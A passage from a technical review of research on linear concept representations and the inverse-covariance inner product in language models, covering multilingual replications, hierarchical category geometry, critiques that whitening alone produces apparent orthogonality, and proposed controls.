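| Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3-8B | 28 language pairs and 3 others | Absolute inverse-covariance cosine | Most language pairs without a common language near zero |
| Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi 3 | Groups of synonyms from WordNet | Inverse-covariance projection of words onto their own concept | Positive for words, near zero for random frames |

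The last row is only a partial replication because Valois and colleagues measured whether words match their own concept, not whether two different concepts are orthogonal.

The study of Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B is closer to the original test. In June 2026, Marinov and colleagues took four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 language pairs. They added three concepts unrelated to language, including male⇒female. They took word pairs from a bilingual dictionary and Google Translate, and kept only words that are single tokens.

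They first repeated Park and colleagues' test of whether the concepts had consistent directions. Male⇒female stood out clearly from random word differences. Most language pairs overlapped partly with the random differences. Closely related pairs such as Dutch and Swedish did worse, though still better than chance.

In the heatmaps, the directions for two changes of language were mostly nearly orthogonal when the changes had no language in common. Marinov and colleagues describe such directions as largely separable, but they use the word more loosely than Park and colleagues, under whose definition no two changes of language are separable. The 31 concepts in the heatmaps form 465 pairs, and 378 of these pair two changes of language, so at most 87 pairs test whether separable concepts are orthogonal.

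Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening a high-dimensional space can by itself make directions nearly orthogonal. They therefore base their argument on the concept directions that are not nearly orthogonal, which they say follow known relationships between languages. Directions that involve German also overlap with capitalisation, as in LLaMA-2.

This is a sensible way to look for structure, but the paper's evidence is mostly visual. The paper also attributes some of the larger values to languages that are poorly represented in the models, and that effect is hard to separate from similarity for a pair like Dutch and Swedish. Comparing the overlaps with a numerical measure of language distance would be more convincing.

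They also conclude that the inverse covariance reduces the overlap between languages. However, their heatmaps don't include the dot product, so there is nothing to compare the overlap with. Such a comparison could also have tested the guess about Gemma, because Qwen3-4B ties its input and output vectors and the other two models don't.

### Effects between languages

Marinov and colleagues found another sign of overlap when they used the word directions as probes on Wikipedia passages. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for word pairs that include French or Spanish clearly separated French passages from Spanish ones, while male⇒female and German⇒English did not. Italian⇒Portuguese also partly separated them, although it involves neither language. This is probably because Spanish shares many spellings with Portuguese, so a Spanish passage raises the probability of some of the Portuguese words in the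 pairs.

They also tested steering at strengths from 0 to 1. In all three models, adding a concept's vector to the context vector shifted the log-odds of the target words in the expected direction, by amounts that varied with the language pair and the tokenisation. As in the steering test on LLaMA-2, the softmax formula guarantees a steady shift, so this is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept.

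Their attempts to control whole passages of generated text had only limited success, and the results depended heavily on the context and on how the words split into tokens. They conclude that reliable control would have to account for tokenisation and for the way a model generates text one token at a time. Making a French token more likely isn't enough if the word needs two more tokens, and each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next.

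## Does the inner product capture categories and hierarchies?

Many concepts have no word pairs because they have no opposite. For example, no word means the same as "dog" except for not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. It also works out how the vectors for a broad category and a narrower one, such as animals and mammals, should be related under a causal inner product.

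Here, "is an animal" is a feature and mammal⇒bird is a contrast. Each attribute has a set of tokens. The set for mammals includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". An attribute is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set for mammals lies inside the set for animals. The contrast dog⇒cat is subordinate to the feature "is a mammal" because dogs and cats are both mammals, but dog⇒eagle is not, because eagles are birds.

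### Features as vectors with a length

Park and colleagues work in whitened coordinates, where the same vector serves as both probe and steering vector. We can write g(y) for the whitened vector of a token y.

A vector represents a feature if adding any positive multiple of it to any context vector makes the feature more likely and leaves the probabilities of separable and subordinate concepts unchanged. The condition on subordinate concepts is new. Without it, the vector for "is an animal" could also make mammals more likely relative to birds, and so mix two concepts.

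It follows that every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector. Adding a vector ℓ to the context vector changes the log-odds of "dog" over "cat" by ℓ·(g(dog) − g(cat)). The contrast between the two words is subordinate to "is an animal", so this change must be zero. The same argument applies to two words that aren't animals, such as "table" and "car". Between an animal and a non-animal, the change must be positive. With a suitable origin for the word vectors, the dot product with a unit vector in the feature's direction is therefore 0 for all non-members and some positive constant b for all members. Park and colleagues make b the length of the feature's vector ℓ_w, which gives

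$$\frac{\ell_w\cdot g(y)}{\lVert \ell_w\rVert^2}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } y \text{ has attribute } w\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The direction for male⇒female had no natural length. Features do, so we can add and subtract them, and ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal represents mammal⇒bird.

Three words in two dimensions can satisfy these conditions exactly:

| Word | g | Product with ℓ_animal = (2, 0) | Product with ℓ_mammal = (2, 2) | Product with ℓ_bird = (2, −2) |
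|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| parrot | (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| table | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding ℓ_animal to a context vector raises the logits of "dog" and "parrot" by 4 each, so it makes animal words more likely without changing the probability of "dog" relative to "parrot".

Park and colleagues expect training to produce such vectors only approximately, with inner products that scatter around b and 0 by amounts that are small compared with b.

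### Parents and children at right angles

Their main theorem states that if an attribute z is subordinate to w, and both have such vectors, then

$$\ell_w\cdot(\ell_z-\ell_w)=0$$

In the example, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is (0, 2), which is orthogonal to (2, 0). The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a part that separates mammals from other animals. Adding ℓ_animal must not change the odds of a mammal over another animal, so under a causal inner product ℓ_animal is orthogonal to that part. By similar arguments, ℓ_animal is orthogonal to mammal⇒bird, plant⇒animal is orthogonal to mammal⇒bird, and the step from organism to animal is orthogonal to the step from animal to mammal.

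The proof assumes that the causal inner product matches word directions with context directions for features too, although the earlier unification theorem covered only concepts with word pairs. The inverse-covariance estimate meets this assumption only approximately. Suppose that animals make up a share p of the vocabulary and mammals a share q, and that both features have exact vectors. The readings, which are 1 for members and 0 for other words, have covariance q(1 − p), and the mammal reading has variance q(1 − q). In whitened coordinates, dividing the first by the second gives

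$$\frac{\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot\ell_{\text{mammal}}}{\lVert\ell_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2}=\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The theorem requires this ratio to be 1. In the three-word vocabulary, p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, so the ratio after whitening is 1/2, and the cosine between ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is −0.5. If we replace "table" with 998 non-animal words at the same point, the cosine becomes −0.001. Most real categories are a small share of the vocabulary, so the approximation should be good. But this also means that once the features have exact vectors, the right angle follows almost automatically from whitening and nested sets of words, so it is more informative to ask how close real features come to having exact vectors.

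### Categories as polytopes

A categorical concept has several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}. Park and colleagues represent it by the convex hull of the values' vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. This hull is a polytope.

This definition also gives a polytope to an arbitrary list such as {dog, sandwich, running}. For a more natural kind of category, they assume that the values exclude one another and that some context vector can produce any given set of probabilities for them. The polytope is then a simplex, which is a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on a single line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal over bird. In a triangle, a movement at right angles to the side between mammal and bird can do this.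 A simplex with k vertices has k − 1 dimensions, so a category of this kind in Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, could have at most 2,049 values.

Park and colleagues projected Gemma-2B's whole vocabulary onto the space spanned by the vectors for mammal, bird and fish. The words for each kind of animal clustered near their own corner of a triangle, and the triangle was orthogonal to the animal vector. They used word lists from ChatGPT-4 for these pictures because WordNet's hierarchy divides animals into less familiar groups such as "chordate". The pictures are suggestive, but according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same shapes and right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not.

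### Estimating a feature from a list of words

For a larger test, Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet. Each category included all the words below it in the hierarchy, with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms added. They kept categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

They estimated each vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction that separates groups. If m_w is the average whitened vector of the category's words and C_w is their covariance matrix, the direction and the vector are

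$$\tilde g_w=\frac{C_w^{-1}m_w}{\lVert C_w^{-1}m_w\rVert},\qquad \ell_w=(\tilde g_w\cdot m_w)\,\tilde g_w$$

The inverse of C_w gives more weight to axes along which the category's words vary less. If their average is (1, 1), with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, the feature's vector points along (1, 10). Its length is the words' average projection onto this direction. A category often has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so its raw covariance matrix has no inverse. Park and colleagues therefore used a smoothed estimate of the matrix and a pseudo-inverse. Using the average m_w as the feature's vector instead gave more scattered readings.

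### Do the vectors carry over to new words?

Park and colleagues fitted a vector for each noun category to 70% of the category's words and tested it on the other 30%. In Gemma-2B, the average readings were close to 1 for the test words and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the word vectors among tokens as a control, the test words' readings fell to about 0.

This is good evidence that most of these categories have a common direction. However, the split makes the test somewhat easier, because "dog" can be among the training words and "dogs" or "Dog" among the test words. The shuffled control doesn't correct for this, since shuffling also destroys the similarity between forms of the same word. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would make the test stricter.

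They then added the vector for a parent contrast, scaled to length 1, and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all pairs:

| Vector added | Change for the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change for the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
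| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages agree well with the theory, but the definition requires the change to be zero for every child pair. A change of 1.22, one standard deviation for mammal⇒reptile, multiplies the odds between two words by about 3.4. The vector for plant⇒animal therefore favours some reptile and mammal words over others, even though it favours neither group on average. The vectors also came from the full word lists, so this wasn't a test on new words.

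### The angles and their baselines

For each WordNet category, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. They did this once with all the words and once with 70% of the words, drawn separately for each category.

| Vectors | All words | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Shuffled | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |
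| Real, with a random category as the parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |

The random-parent baseline shows that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain a cosine near 0 between a − b and b, where a is the child's vector and b is the parent's. If a and b are unrelated and equal in length, they are nearly orthogonal to each other, but the cosine between a − b and b is about −0.71. For that cosine to be near 0, the component of a along b must be about equal to b.

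Nested word lists can produce this even when the vectors carry no meaning, which explains the result for shuffled vectors. Suppose a child category has n words, its parent has N words including the child's, and the shuffled vectors are orthogonal to one another with squared length s. If we represent each category by its average vector, the parent's squared length is s/N. The inner product of child and parent is n·s/(nN), which is also s/N, so the child vector minus the parent vector is orthogonal to the parent. If each average instead uses a separate 70% sample of the category's words, the parent's squared length rises to s/(0.7N) while the inner product stays at s/N on average. For a child half the size of its parent, the cosine between the difference and the parent is then −0.24, close to the measured −0.2.

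Real vectors pass the sampled test because the words of a real category share a component that remains after sampling. Park and colleagues reasonably conclude that the orthogonality reflects the semantic hierarchy, but the property is weaker than it sounds. If each category's vector were the average of its words, a right angle would mean only that mammals have the same average projection onto the animal vector as animals in general. Discriminant analysis also makes this outcome more likely, because it is designed to find a direction along which all of a category's words have similar projections.

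Park and colleagues also expected related categories such as mammals and birds to have similar vectors, since both contain the animal vector. Their heatmap of cosines showed these similarities, which disappeared after shuffling. However, exact features wouldn't behave this way. In the three-word example, ℓ_mammal and ℓ_bird are orthogonal because the inner product of their remaining parts, (0, 2) and (0, −2), cancels the contribution from the part they share. The similarity in Gemma-2B matches the words' meanings, but it suggests that bird words have readings above 0 on the mammal vector.

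The results depended on the choice of inner product. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma-2B's vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parent vectors and difference vectors were no longer close to 0. With whitening, the results for verbs in Gemma-2B and nouns in LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same as for Gemma-2B's nouns.

### An explanation from word counts

A model may have this geometry without needing it to control categories separately. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words near each other in WordNet's hierarchy appear together more often in text, and that this association falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the tree. They then built word vectors using only a curve fitted to this decline. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly orthogonal to the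 parent vectors, while in a baseline with shuffled parents they were far from orthogonal.

Their account also predicts that the leading principal components of a group of related words will separate broad categories before narrower ones. In a small hierarchy of organisms, for example, the components should separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec vectors and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, and thousands of small hierarchies sampled from WordNet matched the prediction much better than shuffled ones. The results were similar with and without whitening, so this part of the hierarchical structure doesn't depend on the inverse covariance, unlike the right angles that Park and colleagues measured.

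The theory applies directly only to models like word2vec, and Nava and Wyart don't derive how a transformer would learn the same pattern. Still, their result makes right angles weaker evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, because ordinary word statistics are enough to produce right angles.

### Larger concepts and set operations

Park and colleagues' method covers only single tokens at the output layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia in the intermediate layers of two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. The researchers fitted a linear map from child to parent for each level and subject area, then tested it on parts of the hierarchy left out of training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps picked the right parent 52% of the time for research topics and 93% for organisations.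 The relevant subspaces had about 150 to 250 dimensions and differed between subject areas, although their internal arrangement was similar. These results are broader evidence that models represent hierarchies linearly, but they don't test the causal inner product, which the method doesn't use.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues define a category only by its members. In Xiong's account, a concept also consists of attributes. A bird, for example, has feathers and lays eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space in two, and a concept is the region past the thresholds of all its attributes. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a meet and a join. The meet of two concepts is the region that satisfies the attributes of both, and their join is the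 narrowest concept that includes both.

Xiong proves that thresholded directions always produce a lattice. This isn't evidence about language models, because any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces one, even if its entries are random. The evidence comes from experiments with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on five WordNet domains, for which GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled the objects. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall, with 100 as the maximum:

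| Task | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of animals | 82.5 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Attributes of events | 71.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Which animal concepts include which | 77.1 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Which plant concepts include which | 70.4 | 71.4 | 57.1 |

A simpler method based on averages scored between 50 and 68 on these tasks. It did worse than Xiong's method in every case but one, the plant hierarchy in Mistral-7B, where it scored 60.5.

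The results for combining concepts are less convincing. The top terms for the join of "sparrow" and "robin" sensibly included "avian" and "songbird". But the meet of "horse" and "zebra" gave "horse", "pony" and "stallion", although no animal is both a horse and a zebra. The formula may be part of the problem, because a meet should have every attribute that either concept has, but Xiong scores each attribute by the lower of the two concepts' values for the meet and the higher for the join. The experiments also used averages of the models' last hidden states without whitening, so they do not test the inverse-covariance inner product.

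### Hierarchical autoencoders

Since the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" overlap, Park and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder would more easily separate "animal" from the difference between "mammal" and "animal" than from "mammal" itself.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built this idea into a network in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each general feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for more specific features, such as "corgi". This autoencoder works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and runs only when the general feature is active. The network represents a corgi as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

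They trained it on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of general features, and one version matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times as much computation. It also learned fewer duplicate features for different languages. For the same sentence in English and French, the two sets of eight most active features differed by 8.4 features on average, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. A difference of 16 would mean the sets had no features in common.

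These results support the hierarchical design but not the causal inner product, because reconstruction errors were measured with ordinary distance during training. Muchane and colleagues tested the inner product separately by training the hierarchical autoencoder on Gemma 2-2B's unembedding vectors for about 186,000 tokens. With whitening, the features for "Queen" included groups of words for royalty and for women, but they found no coherent meaning in the features without it. The difference is large for a change that leaves the model's predictions intact, but they gave only selected examples and no numerical score for how meaningful the features were.

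## Would random words pass the orthogonality test?

Much of the evidence for the inverse-covariance inner product consists of cosines close to zero, but two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also have a cosine close to zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Kayal and Schoots, ICLR 2025 blog track) argues that the right angles and polytopes reported by Park and colleagues follow from whitening and high dimension, so words with nothing in common would produce them too.

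### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained matrix

Golechha and colleagues reran Park and colleagues' code for Gemma-2B with the same settings but different words. They used ChatGPT to generate two new sets of word lists. The first groups emotion words into joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The second has five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

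The nonsense categories formed a simplex much like the one for mammals, birds and fish, with the same apparent right angles. The words for joy scattered around zero on the axis for sadness. The animal categories still formed polytopes when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one.

These results are all plots, with no measured angles. A reader's comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* questions what such plots can show, because the axes come from the same words being plotted. The reader adds that Park and colleagues' code seems to make the two axes perpendicular before plotting.

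A calculation supports the reader's point. Suppose that Gemma-2B's whitened word vectors were pure noise, with variance 1 in each of 2,048 dimensions, and that a category's vector is the average of its 100 words' vectors. Each word contributes a hundredth of its own vector to the average, so its dot product with the average is about 2,048/100 ≈ 20.5. The average's squared length is also about 20.5, and dividing the dot product by it gives the word a reading of about 1. Words outside the list have readings around 0, and the standard deviation in both groups is about √(100/2,048) ≈ 0.22. The plot would therefore show two well-separated groups even though the category is meaningless. But a new word added to the category afterwards would have a reading around 0, because it didn't contribute to the average.

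The nonsense lists also weren't fully random, since most of their words name physical things. A reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random tokens still formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories and less clear right angles.

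A simplex is weak evidence because any four points in a space of 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Park, the first author of both papers, replied that the theory makes a stronger prediction: the words in each category should cluster at that category's corner of the simplex. He said that they are slightly dispersed in practice.

### Why whitening spreads words apart

The theoretical part of the critique starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as words. Let the rows of a matrix X be the V word vectors, and assume that they are linearly independent. X can be written as USRᵀ, where U is a V × V rotation, the columns of R are orthogonal unit vectors, and S holds the spread along each principal axis. Whitening makes all these spreads equal, which leaves URᵀ up to scale. The dot products between the whitened words are then

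$$(UR^\top)(UR^\top)^\top=UU^\top=I$$

so every word is orthogonal to every other, whatever the words mean and whatever the model has learned. (Subtracting the mean first, as Park and colleagues do, changes the cosines from 0 to −1/(V−1), which is negligible for a large vocabulary.)

Any made-up hierarchy then has the right angles that Park and colleagues' theorem predicts. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and of these, a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". The vector for blegg is orthogonal to the difference between lant and nant, even though the categories are meaningless.

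They define the blegg vector as a + b + c and state that its inner product with (lant vector − blegg vector) is 0. For vectors of length 1, the result is 1 − 3 = −2. Using the average instead of the sum makes it 0. The average is also the right choice under Park and colleagues' definition, because it gives every blegg a reading of 1.

Real models have far more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all their words orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the words will still be nearly orthogonal, because random vectors in high dimensions usually are. For whitened vectors of equal length, one can say exactly how nearly. The matrix UUᵀ is no longer the identity, but its squared entries still add up to d. It follows that the root-mean-square cosine between different words is

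$$\sqrt{\frac{V-d}{d\,(V-1)}}$$

The formula gives 0 when V = d, 0.015 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.022 for Gemma-2B. It doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so a low average cosine after whitening is not evidence of learned structure.

Individual pairs of words can still be far from the average, however. The squared cosines between one word and all the others add up to (V − d)/d, which is 6.8 in LLaMA-2-7B. Ten related words with a cosine of 0.5 each would contribute only 2.5 to this total. Whitening therefore allows words with related meanings to stay close together, and the critique's theory doesn't rule this out.

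### How small is small?

The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one is the random unit vector's coordinate along the fixed direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine of two random directions therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.016 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.022 in Gemma-2B.

Among the 351 pairs formed by 27 random directions, the largest cosine should be a little over three standard deviations from zero. That is about 0.05 in LLaMA-2-7B and about 0.07 in Gemma-2B. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest cosine would exceed 0.06 only about 4% of the time.

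The colour scale of Park and colleagues' heatmap is marked in steps of 0.2, which makes it hard to tell a cosine of 0.02 from one of 0.1. But 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it would be a real overlap between two concepts. The many values that look close to zero could therefore reflect exact orthogonality, chance, or small but real overlaps.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that the cosines should be clearly smaller than 1/√d to count as evidence. This would take very precise estimates, but many of the concepts have fewer than 20 word pairs. Comparing them with concepts that aren't separable is more practical. Random directions would give a heatmap with no blocks, so the blocks for verbs and languages seem better evidence than the zeros around them.

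### What shared words can produce

The blocks may also have a trivial explanation. Suppose that all whitened word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, so they contain no information about how words are related. The differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" still share the vector for "accept", and its dot product with itself makes their dot product 1. Each difference has length √2, so their cosine is ½. Neither Park and colleagues nor Golechha and colleagues make this calculation.

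Averaging over many verbs doesn't change this if both lists use the same verbs. If two lists have n_W and n_Z pairs and share m words, each used once per list, the size of the cosine is

$$\frac{m}{2\sqrt{n_W\,n_Z}}$$

The sign depends on whether the shared words come first in both lists or first in one and second in the other. The heatmap of absolute values would look the same either way. The sizes of the lists set an upper limit on the effect:

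| Concepts | Pairs | Shared words | Largest cosine from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept⇒accepts, add⇒adding | 32, 31 | Base verbs | 0.49 |
| accept⇒accepts, accept⇒accepted | 32, 47 | Base verbs | 0.41 |
| accept⇒accepted, accept⇒acceptable | 47, 6 | Base verbs | 0.18 |
| accept⇒accepts, adding⇒added | 32, 34 | None | 0 |
| French⇒German, French⇒Spanish | 35, 35 | French words | 0.50 |
| English⇒French, French⇒German | 46, 35 | French words | 0.44 |
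| English⇒French, German⇒Spanish | 46, 22 | None | 0 |

The actual effect depends on how many words the lists share. If English⇒French and French⇒German have only ten French words in common, the cosine due to shared words falls from 0.44 to 0.12. Words spelled the same in two languages, such as "April" in English and German, would add a little to the effect.

This pattern matches the language block in the heatmap, but a model that has learned about languages could produce the same pattern. If every French word's vector contains the same French component, and the components for different languages are orthogonal and equally long, then English⇒French and French⇒German have a cosine of magnitude ½ even when their lists have no words in common. The block alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

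If a concept's pairs have a common direction, shared words matter less as the lists get longer. Suppose that the part of each difference specific to its two words is twice as long as the common part, and that the common parts of two concepts are orthogonal. Two lists built on the same 32 verbs then have a cosine of 0.06, while two lists built on the same six verbs have a cosine of 0.2. Shared words could therefore explain the whole verb block only if the pairs for each concept had almost nothing in common.

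### Which results does the critique affect?

Tests on held-out words show that the vectors of words in a real concept or category have something in common. In LLaMA-2-7B, held-out pairs aligned with their concept better than random pairs did, and in Gemma-2B, held-out words from WordNet categories had readings that weren't near 0. Unrelated vectors would have produced neither result. Golechha and colleagues didn't test their nonsense categories on held-out words, but the calculation above suggests that truly random ones would fail such a test.

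Unrelated word vectors don't explain the steering results either. If the word vectors were unrelated and "king" and "queen" were among the concept's pairs, adding the male⇒female vector would raise the logit of "queen", lower that of "king" and leave that of "King" unchanged. The log-odds of "King" over "king" would then rise half as much as those of "queen" over "king". If "king" and "queen" weren't among the pairs, neither should change. In LLaMA-2-7B, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose clearly while those of "King" over "king" barely moved, which fits neither case. The result makes sense if "King" and "king" have similar vectors, so that steering lowers both logits. This is evidence that the model has learned relations between words, but the test used only a handful of words.

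The Gemma-2B comparison, where the heatmap made sense only under the inverse covariance, is more vulnerable because random words could produce part of the contrast. If 40 of 4,096 axes held half of a vocabulary's variance, the cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the largest of 351 would be about 0.25. Whitening would reduce these figures to 0.016 and 0.05. A heatmap can therefore become much cleaner after whitening even if its concepts are meaningless. The comparison supports the inner product only if whitening also preserves or reveals overlaps between related concepts.

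Some evidence suggests that whitening does more than push all words apart. In the examples that Muchane and colleagues selected, their autoencoder found coherent groups of words only after whitening. If whitening only pushed words apart, it should have left less structure to find.

The critique led to better evidence on hierarchies. In a reply to the earlier version, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and said a new version of the preprint included them. These random-parent and shuffled baselines show that neither high dimension nor nested word lists fully explain the right angles. But shuffled vectors passed when the lists were nested, which supports the critics' point about made-up categories. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the critics called the new shuffling controls much better.

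### Should joy and sadness be opposites?

Golechha and colleagues also object that joy and sadness are opposites, so words for joy should have negative readings on the sadness vector. They conclude that a transformation that makes opposites look orthogonal is unsuitable for studying models and makes steering in both directions impossible.

The earlier version of the critique described the sadness vector as orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy. Park pointed out that the plot couldn't show this, because it used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, but none for joy. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between sadness and the difference was 0.68. The cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, about ten standard deviations above chance in Gemma-2B. The sadness and joy vectors are therefore somewhat similar rather than opposed or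 orthogonal, perhaps because both represent emotions.

The theory predicts that joy words will scatter around zero. Every non-member of a feature should have a reading of 0, and "bliss" is as much a non-member of sadness as "table" is. Subtracting the sadness vector only makes sad words less likely. To steer from sadness to joy, one adds the joy vector minus the sadness vector, which treats the two emotions as ends of a scale. The complaint is still a useful warning against treating a feature's negative as its opposite.

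Park and colleagues' other defence is less convincing. According to the critics, they argued by email that joy and sadness are causally separable because some contexts should make words for both more likely. For example, "At the wedding she felt" might raise the probability of both kinds of word relative to words like "table". But separable concepts should be orthogonal under a causal inner product, and a cosine of 0.22 is well above chance. If researchers decide which concepts are separable after seeing the angles, they can make almost any angle fit the theory.

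### A test that could tell the difference

Yao and colleagues describe the dispute as a question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. Naming the inner product makes the claim precise, but it doesn't show whether random words would pass the same test. A more decisive experiment would compare results on which the two accounts disagree:

| Cosine between | If word vectors are unrelated | If each verb form has a learned component |
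|---|---|---|
| Separable concepts | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| accept⇒accepts and accept⇒accepted, same verbs | About ½ | Clearly above 0 |
| The same concepts, different verbs | Near 0 | Clearly above 0 |
| Two halves of one concept's list | Near 0 | Clearly above 0 |

Researchers would publish a list marking each pair of concepts as separable, not separable or outside the definition before computing any angles. Each word, along with its capitalised and plural forms, would appear in only one concept's word list, so shared words couldn't explain any remaining overlap between two concepts.

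Each real concept would also need matched random controls. For a concept with 20 word pairs, researchers could build thousands of false concepts from 20 random pairs, matched for word frequency, capitalisation and part of speech. The cosines between false concepts would show how much overlap to expect by chance for lists of that kind. This baseline is better than 1/√d, which ignores anything the words in a list happen to share.

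Comparing the directions computed from the two halves of each list would show how reliable the list's direction is. If the two halves have a cosine of 0.4 within each of two concepts, and halves from different concepts have a cosine of 0.04, the noise-corrected estimate of the cosine between the concepts is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. If a concept's halves barely agree, a cosine near zero with another concept is weak evidence that the two are orthogonal.

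The most informative cases would be separable concepts that overlap under the dot product, as frequent⇒infrequent does with many others in LLaMA-2-7B. We wouldn't expect these to be orthogonal by chance, so the inner product has a real overlap to remove. The false concepts would show how much whitening reduces overlaps in general, and an inner product with the same variances along randomly chosen axes would show whether the choice of axes matters. The inverse covariance would pass if it reduced the overlap between separable concepts more than these controls did, while preserving the overlap between concepts that aren't separable.

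## Does the inner product describe the network's internal activations?

The network combines context vectors with unembedding vectors only at its end. Most probing and steering happens earlier, on the residual stream, the activations that each layer adds its output to and passes to the next. Park and colleagues leave to future work how the causal inner product applies to these activations.

At the last layer, the word vectors fully determine what a displacement of the context vector does. A displacement in a middle layer first passes through the remaining layers, which can rotate, amplify or cancel it. (Carrying the output metric back through those layers gives an inner product that depends on the text.)

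The space also changes between the network's input and its output. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's input vector with its unembedding vector in models that use separate matrices for the two, and finds them largely orthogonal. The residual stream starts from the input vectors, so there is little reason to expect the covariance of the unembedding vectors to describe it in the early layers. Tied models, which use the same matrix for both, don't have this mismatch. But nearly all the models whose token vectors overlap strongly with one another are tied, which fits Park and colleagues' guess about why the dot product worked so badly in Gemma-2B.

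There is a problem with coordinates too. The last step in LLaMA-2 multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Suppose we halve the first of these numbers and double the first entry of every unembedding vector. All the logits stay the same, and so do all the activations before that step, but Cov(γ) changes. Whitening the vocabulary multiplies context vectors by Cov(γ)^(1/2), so the matching inner product for two displacements a and b is aᵀCov(γ)b. Let Cov(γ) start as the identity matrix, and let a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1):

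| Where a and b are | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4·(½·½) − 1 = 0 |
| Middle layer | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4·(1·1) − 1 = 3 |

The last-layer displacements shrink to (½, 1) and (½, −1), which cancels the change in the covariance. Nothing changes in the middle layers, so the displacements there stay the same and the new covariance raises their cosine from 0 to 0.6. Merging the learned multipliers into the unembedding vectors before computing the covariance avoids this particular problem.

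### Carrying concepts between languages

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal began *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* by asking whether the causal inner product helps transfer a concept vector from one language to another. They tested 17 models on English–French, Spanish–German, French–German and French–Spanish. For each pair, they whitened the concept vectors and fitted the rotation that best mapped one language's vectors onto the other's.

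They compared this with plain alignment, which skips the whitening, and with a control that whitens along randomly chosen axes. A covariance matrix can be written as VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are the principal axes and Λ holds the variances along them (the spectrum). The control keeps Λ and replaces V with the random axes.

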